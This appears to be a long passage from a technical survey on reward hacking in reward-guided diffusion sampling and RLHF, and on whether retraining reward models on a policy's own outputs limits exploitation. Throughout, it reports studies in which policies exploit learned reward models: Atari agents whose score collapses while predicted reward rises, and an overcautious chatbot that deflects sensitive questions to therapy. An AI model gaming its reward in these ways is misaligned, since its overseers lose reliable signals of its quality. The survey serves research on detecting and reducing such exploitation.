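next state = ordinary next state + α · (size of the ordinary step) · ĝ

ĝ is the register's gradient, rescaled to a fixed size, so α is the size of the push as a fraction of the step the sampler would have taken without it. α is 0.30 above noise level 0.8, 0.05 between levels 0.8 and 0.2, and zero below 0.2, because late corrections helped little and could distort details.

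On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, guidance towards HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70. Two separate measures of image quality also improved: MUSIQ rose from 73.2 to 75.0 and CLIP-IQA from 0.694 to 0.728. A control run applied pushes of the same size in the direction of ordinary text guidance. Its HPSv3 score was only 8.50, but it produced about half of the gain in MUSIQ and three quarters of the gain in CLIP-IQA. The guidance towards HPSv3 therefore caused the higher reward, but much of the improvement in image quality may have come from stronger guidance in any sensible direction.

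A further experiment may show the start of exploitation. When the researchers doubled the middle value of α to 0.10, HPSv3 rose slightly from 10.34 to 10.44, while two separate quality measures fell, MUSIQ from 74.9 to 74.2 and CLIP-IQA from 0.730 to 0.712. The same pattern appeared with all five numerical solvers they tried, though these results are not fully independent because the solvers shared the same prompts. The changes are also small, and both quality measures stayed above their unguided values. The extra guidance came at moderate noise levels, where images are easier to judge than at the start. Feng and colleagues did not vary the early guidance in the same way, or compare the registers with a scorer trained on clean images at equal values of α.

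Their fine-tuning results on FLUX.1-dev, a larger image generator, include a comparison that changes only the optimizer. All four methods below optimized the same scorer, HPSv3.

| Method | What it uses | HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
| ReFL | HPSv3's gradient | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
| AlignProp | HPSv3's gradient | 11.83 | 59.4 | 0.481 |
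| Flow-GRPO | HPSv3's scores only | 12.06 | 75.9 | 0.697 |
| Diffusion-NFT | HPSv3's scores only | 11.54 | 75.1 | 0.695 |

ReFL and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same score, but image quality collapsed under ReFL and improved under Flow-GRPO. The scorer's training data cannot explain the difference. Methods that follow the gradient may have produced images less like that data, though nobody measured this. Even if they did, the optimizer determined whether the model generated such images.

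### Penalizing only the suspicious images

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to images outside the reward model's training distribution. It argues that the standard remedy, a KL penalty on every image, also slows learning on images that the reward model scores accurately.

GARDO instead penalizes only the images with the most doubtful scores, about 10% of all images. It finds them by comparing the reward being optimized with two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the first but only 40% on average on the other two, the gap of 55 points marks it as suspicious. GARDO also periodically resets the penalty's reference point to the current generator, so the penalty doesn't tie the generator to its original state. It gives extra credit to good images that differ from others made for the same prompt.

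In one experiment, GenEval was the reward for 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With no penalty, GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3, which was not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With a light penalty on every image, HPSv3 ended at 10.17, but GenEval reached only 0.81. GARDO also reached 0.95 on GenEval and prevented most of the drop in HPSv3, which ended at 9.27.

This is good evidence for the remedy, but weaker evidence for the diagnosis. GenEval checks objects, colours and positions, so an image with a noisy background and visual artefacts can pass even when the checker works correctly. The reward is therefore incomplete even on familiar images. Disagreement between reward models flags such cases as readily as off-distribution ones, and He and colleagues did not separate the two. A smaller experiment on FLUX.1-dev did optimize a learned reward, HPSv2. Ordinary reinforcement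 learning added unnecessary detail to the images in that experiment, and GARDO did better on rewards not used in training.

### Reward models that score partial text

In text, the equivalent of guided sampling is reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. At each position, the model proposes its k most likely next tokens. A reward model rates the text so far with each candidate added, and the sampler chooses in proportion to

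π_init(token | text so far) · exp( s · R(text so far + token) )

where s acts as the guidance weight. ARGS, a method from 2024, did this with a reward model trained only on complete responses.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that training a reward model only on complete responses leaves the scores of partial responses undetermined. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of complete responses, so a reward model could fit the data perfectly and still give every unfinished response a score of zero. It would then provide no guidance during decoding until the last token.

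The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network may still generalize sensibly from whole responses to partial ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found in a test on 50 prompts that the correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily as the response grew. Some of that rise is inevitable, because a nearly complete response is nearly the same text as the final one. The point where the text is cut off can also distort the score. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that half a word at the end can lower the score of the better response.

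Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured the two kinds of accuracy separately. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and measured how often a reward model for complete responses favoured the opening of the response that people had preferred as a whole. It did so in 57% of pairs after five tokens and 60% after fifty. They also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of people to judge the openings themselves, and agreement with these judgments was above 65% at every length. The reward models were better at rating how an opening reads than at predicting how the response turns out. No scorer could reach the 100% that the researchers treat as ideal for prediction, because five tokens rarely determine which response will be better.

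Rashid and colleagues' remedy resembles noise-aware training. They cut the training responses at random points, gave each opening the label of its complete response, and trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. They proved that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two openings' scores gives the probability that the first complete response beats the second. But that probability applies to continuations like those in the training data, and guided decoding may produce different ones.

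A separate reward model for complete responses then judged the results. When both methods always chose the top-scoring token, training on openings raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06 for summaries of Reddit posts, and from 0.01 to 0.21 on a set of general instructions. It made no difference for dialogue, where both methods scored −0.97. For the summaries, the researchers gave an existing reward model an extra round of training on openings, so some of that gain may come from the additional training.

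Later papers disagree about what the score of an unfinished text should mean. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) defines it as the expected final reward given the text so far. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) defines it as the reward of the best possible continuation, and proves that an ideal scorer of this kind never ranks the opening of the best response below another opening. It notes that Rashid and colleagues' method lacks this guarantee. However, the best continuation may be one that the language model would almost never write.

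Xie and colleagues warn that inherited labels can teach a reward model to favour openings that people would reject. They kept only the pairs on which a reference reward model agreed with the inherited label, and gave more weight to pairs it scored confidently. When GPT-4 compared the results with unguided responses, the combined share of wins and ties rose by 0.7 points with one language model and 2.7 with the other for token-by-token decoding. It rose by 6.0 and 4.7 points when the same reward models picked the best of 64 complete responses. That task involves no partial text, so fixing the mismatch can't explain the whole benefit. As with DiNa-LRM, training on unfinished examples may also have improved judgement of finished ones, or the reward models may have picked up some of the reference model's knowledge.

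Much less research has tested how well scorers withstand optimization in this setting. Rashid and colleagues varied the guidance weight for their scorer trained on openings. With ten candidate tokens, the average reward for summaries, as judged by the separate model, was 3.35 at a weight of 1, 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2, and 2.65 at 2.5. With fifteen candidates, it was still rising at 2.5. Too much guidance from a scorer trained on openings can therefore also lower this reward. The researchers did not run the same test on the scorer trained on complete responses, so it is unknown which scorer's results would peak at a lower weight.

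## Experiments on retraining reward models when the true reward is known

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test of how a scorer's training data affect exploitation. Researchers can train one policy against a fixed reward model and another against a reward model that they keep retraining on the policy's own outputs, then compare the two policies by a true reward that neither was directly trained on. The true reward is known when the task is a video game with a built-in score, or when a large gold reward model stands in for human judgement.

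### Reward models frozen in Atari games

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and other tasks, using a reward model fitted to comparisons of the agents' behaviour. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the rallies became extremely long.

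Their explanation is that an agent encounters different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward. This is plausible for Pong, because a beginner loses most points, so its games would contain few examples of scoring.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games and froze the reward model at the end of training. The reward model's input was the screen with the score blacked out, and it learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program with access to the true score picked the better clip. The researchers collected 500 comparisons at the start and the rest over the course of the agent's training. They added new comparisons to the old ones, so the final reward model had learned from every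 stage of the agent's progress.

They then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though a finished one should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

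The collapse probably happened because the second agent found loopholes that the first agent, whose behaviour had supplied the training clips, had never found. A shortage of data cannot explain it, since the frozen reward model had learned from as many comparisons as the changing one ever did and had just guided the first agent to a good score. One round of training on one optimizer's samples therefore does not protect a reward model against another run, even on the same game.

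Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduced one of these collapses as an example of an agent gaming its reward model. They argue that continual retraining helps because it adapts the reward model to the situations the agent now visits, and because it lets people spot an exploit and mark it down. People can correct a specific error this way only after the agent has found the exploit, whereas adapting the reward model to the agent's usual behaviour might prevent some exploits from starting.

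The experiment gives stronger evidence that retraining on the agent's own behaviour corrects exploits than that it prevents them. Ibarz and colleagues also saw the game score drop while the predicted reward rose in some runs with a changing reward model, especially when the labels contained errors, but those drops were temporary. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

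The new agents did not suffer such a large loss in the other six games. Leike and colleagues point out a limit of retraining. A reward model should also be accurate about behaviour the agent has not tried, so that it can steer the agent towards good options and away from bad ones, but the agent's own clips contain no examples of such behaviour.

### What the gold-reward curves predict

For language models, Gao and colleagues calculated how much retraining should help if the curve they had fitted to gold reward in reinforcement learning held in every round. That curve is d · (α − β · log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence.

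Suppose developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in the stages add up. Each stage then contributes (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)), and the total is

d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

Retraining therefore adds β · d · log k to the gold reward. The benefit is larger for policies that move further, and it comes entirely from weakening the later decline. Retraining does not remove errors that reduce the early gain α, such as random noise in the scores.

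Setting the slope to zero shows that with k stages, the peak in gold reward moves from d = exp(α/β − 1) to k times that distance, or k² times the KL divergence, and becomes k times as high. With four stages, gold reward would peak at 16 times the KL divergence. At a fixed total distance, each added stage still helps less than the one before. The second adds 0.69 · β · d, the third adds 0.41 · β · d and the fourth adds 0.29 · β · d.

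According to the formula, retraining helps only if each stage moves the policy less than exp(α/β). A stage that moves it further contributes a negative amount, and later stages of the same length reduce the total even more.

Gao and colleagues did not test these predictions, and they expected the formula to fail once the stages became very short. A test of retraining also needs careful controls, because the peak in gold reward can move without any change in the training distribution. In their other experiments, gold reward peaked at a higher KL divergence for larger reward models, even though the models were trained on the same 90,000 comparisons.

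Training on more comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold reward, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

### Four rounds on a language model

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining of reward models, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the retrained reward models had 70 million or 160 million. All prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chatbots.

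In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model labeled the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty barely restrained the policy because its coefficient was only 0.0001, which subtracted 0.02 points of reward at 200 nats from the starting policy. They measured gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds in most conditions.

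In the first round, gold reward fell sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, provided the policy had restarted from its original state. The sharp fall matters more than the sign, since the zero point of a reward scale can be arbitrary.

The result fits the claim about exploitation, but it concerns the policy's collapse more than the peak in gold reward. This is because the researchers report the KL at which the first round's policy collapses, but not the KL at which gold reward is highest in each round.

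They also tested three ways of choosing the comparisons for the latest reward model. The table gives the results for policies that restarted from their original state.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Policies that wrote the answers | Gold reward beyond about 200 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1,000 | Starting policy | Negative |
| Round 4, newest data only | 1,000 | Policy from round 3 | Positive |
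| Round 4, sample from every round | 1,000 | Starting policy and policies from rounds 1 to 3 | Positive |
| Round 4, all data pooled | 4,000 | Starting policy and policies from rounds 1 to 3 | Positive |

Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But the pooled reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the others. It was also trained on more than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, although that threshold may not apply to other models.

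The table roughly separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its source. The last two rows use different amounts of data from the same policies, so pooling beats sampling because it provides more data. The first two rows use the same amount of data from different policies, so the large improvement between them can't come from quantity and probably comes from the source of the answers. This comparison is the experiment's cleanest evidence for the claim, but the newest-data condition had only four seeds.

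The source of the answers could matter for at least two reasons. The round-3 policy had been optimized against its own reward model, so its answers probably included some that exploited that model's mistakes. Labelling these answers gives the next reward model training data on those specific mistakes, as in the Atari games. Answers from an optimized policy may also be more informative in general, for instance if they include more high-scoring responses, on which reward models tend to be poorly calibrated.

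A policy in the fourth round is also in much the same position as the new Atari agent, because its reward model stays fixed throughout the round and was trained on data from other policies. Yet this reward model remained far more reliable than the frozen ones in the three worst games. One possible reason is that every language model run began from the same fine-tuned policy, so successive runs may have changed in similar ways and encountered similar reward model errors. The Atari agent learned from scratch, so it had more freedom to develop different behavior.

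Restarting the policy may also explain why the mixed sample did slightly better than the newest data alone. The policy has to progress from ordinary answers to highly optimized ones again, and the mixed sample covers more of that range. Old data weakened the correction in the earlier straight-line example, but a more flexible reward model can more easily fit old and new answers at once.

### Evidence that the match itself matters

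Wolf and colleagues also tracked the mismatch between the reward model under test and the gold reward model during training. They put both models' scores on a common scale and measured how far apart the two distributions were, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.

With pooled data, the discrepancy fell as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the reward model's training data, then rose again at higher KL divergences. The rise was fastest in the first round. With only the newest data, the discrepancy stayed low throughout the final round. This is more specific evidence than a later collapse, because it links the reward model's error to how far the policy's answers are from the training data.

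However, the statistic compares the two sets of scores as wholes, regardless of which answer received which score. If a reward model gave the same set of scores as the gold model but assigned them to the wrong answers, the discrepancy would be zero. A low discrepancy therefore doesn't rule out serious mistakes about which answers are better.

In another test, the researchers kept the reward models from all four rounds and averaged their scores instead of training one model on the pooled data. Together, these models had learned from the same 4,000 comparisons as the pooled model, but at 70 million parameters each, they performed worse than it did and about as well as the newest reward model alone. Averaging the models' parameters gave similar results. So the benefit of pooling depended on one model learning from all the comparisons together.

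With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both did much better, approaching the performance of pooling by the fourth round. Larger reward models also did better overall, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that size affects overoptimization even when the data stay the same.

### The plateau after three rounds

Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every condition. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts diminishing returns at a fixed distance, so a plateau alone does not mean that retraining has stopped working. But the formula applies only roughly here, because it describes a policy that continues from stage to stage, while the most successful runs restarted the policy each time.

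Wolf and colleagues connect the question of where repeated retraining ends to performative prediction, the theory of models that change the data they later learn from. In that theory, a reward model is stable if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the policy's answers produces the same reward model. In the earlier straight-line example, the reward model is stable at m = 1, where the refitted line is flat.

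The theory guarantees that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable point if the training loss meets smoothness and curvature conditions and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that the last condition generally fails in RLHF, where a slight change in reward can lead to a very different best policy. Repeated retraining could therefore keep uncovering new exploits instead of settling, and four rounds are too few to tell which happens.

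### Policies that retraining did not rescue

In the results so far, the policy restarted from its original state in every round. The researchers also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, drawing the reward model's data from every round as they did in one of the restarted conditions. The restarted policies improved with each round, but the continued ones overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

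When a policy continues from the previous round, the reward model has just been trained on new answers from that exact policy. A restarted policy begins further from those answers. If starting each round on familiar inputs were enough to prevent exploitation, continuing should have worked at least as well as restarting.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that after long optimization the policy's answers had become much less varied. That would weaken both reward model training and reinforcement learning. A reward model learns little about what makes an answer good from comparing two nearly identical ones, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen good answers that the policy still sometimes writes. On this reading, the later rounds are more like failed steering than renewed exploitation.

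The failure is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' formula. Each round lasted 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, and the gold reward collapsed during the first round. That damage persists into the next round unless the policy is restarted.

The researchers got better results from a compromise, in which they started each round with the policy's parameters set to a weighted average of their values at the start and end of the previous round. These policies improved steadily on average but did not catch up with the restarted ones, and the seeds that had overoptimized most severely did not recover. Restarting, however, discards whatever the policy had learned and limits how far it can improve over several rounds.

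### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues avoided collecting new labels by using the importance weighting described earlier. They periodically retrained the reward model, each time reweighting the original comparisons to match the current policy.

The researchers first tested the method on a small artificial problem where each answer was a point on a plane and the true reward had many peaks and valleys. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to represent it. The model ranked the starting policy's samples well but quickly became inaccurate as the policy changed, and the true reward fell after an early improvement. When they retrained the reward model with the full importance weights after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the best reward in three stages. This result supports the covariate-shift argument in a problem designed to satisfy its assumptions.

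They then trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. The starting policy produced about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters chose the better one in each pair. They scored each trained policy by how often the gold reward model preferred its summaries to the reference ones in the dataset. They compared their method with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF, run with the original reward model throughout.

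With a 1-billion-parameter policy, PPO won 62.9% of the comparisons. The new method won 71.4% with two stages of training and 73.6% with three, without new labels. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 2.9 points. PPO and the three-stage method both trained on 300,000 samples, so the extra stages did not add optimization steps.

The method also beat ordinary training in single-seed runs with larger policies. The win rate rose from 47.3% to 75.4% with 2.8 billion parameters, and from 64.9% to 79.8% with 6.9 billion. It rose less on short chatbot instructions, from 21.3% to 24.5% for one model and from 66.1% to 69.5% for another. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

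### What caused the improvement

At the start of each stage, the method changes two things besides the reward model's training distribution, so these results may support correcting that distribution less strongly than they appear to. The method measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. It also resets the optimizer and the value function, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will earn. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately with the 1-billion-parameter policy and a single seed.

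| Training method | Win rate | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the full method's advantage over PPO (7.9 of 12.1 points). That run kept the original reward model, trained only on the starting policy's answers. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the differences between seeds in the main experiment, so a single run cannot establish them firmly.

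In the third row, the policy was allowed to move further and earned more gold reward with the same frozen reward model. Ordinary PPO had therefore stopped improving partly because the penalty held it back, while the original reward model could still provide useful guidance. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but even the best strength did not match the full method. The researchers did not tune the penalty for their own method.

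The importance weights were almost flat because they were raised to the power of 0.001. Even a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times more likely counted only about 1.1 times as much as before. In the main experiments, the researchers also capped each weight at 10 before applying this power, so no pair could count more than about 0.2% extra (10^0.001 ≈ 1.002). Weights could fall further than that, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely counted about 0.9 times as much as before.

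Ackermann and colleagues suggest thinking of this as averaging the likelihood ratio over an answer's tokens. For the 106-token answers in their chatbot experiments, averaging would require a power of about 0.009, so the weights they actually used were even flatter.

In a single-seed comparison without the cap, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. The win rate didn't change consistently as the weights got stronger, although it might be expected to if reweighting caused the improvement. Stronger weights correct more of the mismatch but also add variance, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The results are equally compatible with the weights having little effect.

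The timing of retraining supports the same conclusion. Retraining after every 100,000 samples gave a higher final gold reward than retraining more often, although frequent retraining keeps the reward model closer to the current policy. The researchers suggest that frequent resets disrupt learning because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each one. They may well be right, but then the benefits of a closer match were small enough for this unrelated problem to outweigh them.

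A useful control would retrain the reward model at the same intervals with every weight set to 1. Even on identical data, retraining can produce a reward model with slightly different errors, and an exploit that worked on the old one may fail on the new one. The published ablations do not include this run, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from reweighting and how much from replacing the reward model.

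The gains eventually levelled off, as they did in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. In a longer run with one seed, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three stages to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five. But the reward model here never received new labels, so the two plateaus may have different causes.

### Using the policy's answers without labels

Researchers can also train the reward model on the current policy's answers without asking anyone to compare them. Ackermann and colleagues tested one such method, RLP-SPG, as a baseline. It generates ten answers to each prompt and groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, the method labels an answer from that group as better than an answer from another group.

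The reward model then trains on the right kind of input, but the labels are guesses. In the main summarization test, this method won 57.1% of comparisons, less than the 62.9% for PPO with the original reward model, though its results varied widely between seeds. It also did worse than PPO in two of the three other tests that used it. Training on familiar inputs helps little if the labels are poor. Treating the most common answer as the best is also risky, because a policy that has learned an exploit will use it often, and the method may then label the exploit as good.

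*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, which trains a reward model on labelled comparisons from one source and unlabelled answers from another, without guessing the missing labels. In RLHF, the unlabelled answers come from the current policy. An additional network, the critic, learns to identify the source of an answer from the reward model's internal representations. The reward model learns to rank the labelled pairs correctly while making its representations of the two sources as similar as possible.

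They justify this with a bound on the reward model's error on the unlabelled source:

error on new answers ≤ error on labelled answers + ½ · K · W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers, roughly how far one source's answers would have to move on average to match the other's. K limits how quickly the reward can change between similar answers. DIAL reduces the distance between the model's *representations* of the answers, since it cannot change the answers themselves.

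Similar representations do not guarantee correct rankings. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that a reward model could align the two sources in a way that loses the concept it was supposed to transfer. This risk seems especially relevant to exploitation, because answers that exploit a reward model differ from the original answers, and sometimes that difference is what makes them bad. A reward model trained to ignore that difference would be easier to exploit.

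The researchers tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on 227 prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that a chatbot should either answer or refuse. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. The true reward was whether the policy made the right choice, as judged with the help of a larger language model. The researchers trained one group of policies against a fixed reward model. For the other group, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers after each of 20 passes over the prompts.

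Averaged over three seeds, the policies trained with DIAL learned faster and did better on held-out prompts. Applying DIAL's learning-rate schedule to the fixed reward model did not improve its results, so the schedule alone does not explain the gains. But the experiment is small, and faster learning does not imply a later peak. A binary choice between answering and refusing also gives a policy fewer ways to exploit a reward model than open-ended writing does.

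DIAL's other results make it harder to attribute the gain to correcting for a change in distribution. In one test, Wu and Choudhury gave the reward model only ten labelled comparisons about safety, plus a large set of unlabelled answers from the same distribution. DIAL raised the reward model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% even though there was no shift to correct. The unlabelled answers must have helped the reward model generalize from very few labels, and they could have done the same during reinforcement learning.

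## Retraining judged by human labels and outside benchmarks

Studies that use real human preferences have no gold reward, so developers have to ask people which policy they prefer or use a benchmark that played no part in training. Both are expensive, and most of these studies therefore compare policies at only a few points. This makes them better evidence on whether retraining helps than on where quality peaks.

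### Collecting labels while the policy learns

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared frozen and retrained reward models using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. In the offline version, people compared only the starting model's outputs, and the reward model stayed fixed. In the online version, people kept comparing the current policy's outputs as it trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels so far. Both versions used the same number of labels.

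The policies either continued a passage of fiction in a given style or summarized a text. People then compared the outputs of the two finished policies.

| Task | Labels | Share preferring the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

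Retraining made no difference on the style tasks but seemed to help with summaries. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needed very little data, since 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. The policies also had less room to drift on the style tasks, because they wrote only 24 tokens at a time and an adjustable penalty held their KL divergence near 6 or 10 nats. The original reward model may have remained accurate that close to the starting policy.

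The summarization result is less reliable than it appears because each figure compares one training run with another. On Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with 60,000 online labels to one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels should not make a policy worse. On an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, the online policy scored about three points higher on news articles and 0.1 points higher on Reddit posts. The researchers warn that even the larger gap could be mostly noise.

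The people judging the summaries also came from the pool that had supplied the labels. They preferred the online policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, though 71% of the sentences in those summaries were copied whole from the post. In its summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied. Copying made the summaries more accurate, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were using it as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers did not notice this in time, partly because it was hard to check labellers' work during training. Retraining cannot correct a mistake that the labellers keep making, even though it keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's outputs.

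Because of these difficulties, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains on each batch. Iterated RLHF usually works this way.

### Weekly updates and weakness at high scores

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained chatbots at Anthropic in batches. They retrained their reward models, which they called preference models, about once a week.

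They first measured how reliable a fixed preference model was by splitting their comparisons in half at random, training one preference model on each half, and optimizing a policy against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the preference model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other one did. Larger preference models were more robust.

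Both preference models had learned from the same distribution, so the policy's answers were equally unfamiliar to both. The gap between their scores therefore shows that the policy had learned to exploit errors particular to one model. Errors that both models shared would not show up in the gap, so exploitation may have started before the gap appeared.

The preference models were also poorly calibrated at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attributed to a lack of very good answers in the training data. To address this, they used iterated RLHF, pooling old and new comparisons and training a new policy each round. They deployed several versions of the policy at once to offset the loss of variety that reinforcement learning causes.

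Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting chatbots to earlier ones, but the new preference model had about 20% more data and the training settings had improved. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two policies of 52 billion parameters with identical settings but different preference models. One preference model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other learned from the same number, split equally among answers from early models, answers picked by best-of-n sampling, and answers from policies trained in previous rounds of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

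This is the best controlled of the human-judged results, because the amount of data cannot explain the difference. It agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that the source of the answers matters. But both preference models stayed frozen while their policies trained, so the experiment compares two training sets, not a frozen scorer with a continually retrained one. Each policy's reinforcement learning prompts also came from its own dataset. And the mixed data may have helped because training on good answers lets a preference model make finer distinctions, whether or not those answers resemble what the new policy would write.

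Nearly all the comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so answers from much smaller policies were unfamiliar to the preference models from the start. Training against the preference models' scores still improved policies more than fifty times smaller, although the smaller policies trained less stably, which the researchers attribute to this mismatch.

The other observation comes from earlier in the project, when many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. One policy's scores on harmful requests had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the preference model's training data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still within the usual range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too far for harmlessness and not far enough for helpfulness.

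This looks like a small example of the claim, since one policy was exploiting the scorer only where its scores were unusual. But refusing is also easier to learn than helping. The researchers had also asked people comparing answers to harmful requests to pick the *more* harmful one, so the data contained few thoughtful refusals. More data of the same kind might not have helped if a flat refusal counted as the least harmful answer.

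### What accuracy on new samples can show

Even the final preference model, trained on all the data, overestimated how much the policy had improved. Bai and colleagues converted its scores into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and found that these showed much larger gains than ratings based on crowdworkers' choices.

Much of the gap came from a change in the conversations. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworker tests, the models being compared wrote all the chatbot's replies. When the researchers applied the same preference model to the test conversations, its estimate was considerably closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. A reward model trained on the policy's latest replies can therefore still be given unfamiliar conversations. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately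 Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model was more sensitive to unfamiliar responses than to unfamiliar prompts.

Testing the reward model on each new policy's answers is not a reliable way to track this problem, because better answers are harder to tell apart and accuracy can fall even on familiar kinds of answers. The final preference model of Bai and colleagues chose the preferred answer in 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, 70% for answers picked by best-of-n sampling, and 67% for answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. It had been trained on all three kinds, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the drop.

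*Llama 2* (2023) supports this reading. Meta collected over a million comparisons in weekly batches to train its chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, using the chatbot's latest versions to keep the reward model on-distribution. It trained five successive versions of the chatbot. On a test set drawn from every batch, the final reward model for helpfulness agreed with people 63.2% of the time. Agreement was 80.7% when people had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A fall in accuracy from one version to the next could therefore mean that the two answers in each pair had become more alike.

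Reward-model accuracy was still improving as Meta added data, but each new batch changed both the amount of data and its source. Meta does not report training a matching policy against a frozen reward model, so its results show that frequent updating is workable but not how much exploitation it prevented.

Meta also kept comparisons of other companies' models in the reward model's training data, because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help prevent reward hacking. The third version of the policy learned only from the second version's best answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions, which it says fixed the problem.

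*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) combines several of these choices. In each of three rounds, the researchers retrained a preference model on all past data and restarted the policy from its original state. This approach beat methods that collected no new data. However, another preference model supplied the labels, so the experiment was closer to a gold-reward simulation than to a test with people.

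### Retraining on known exploits

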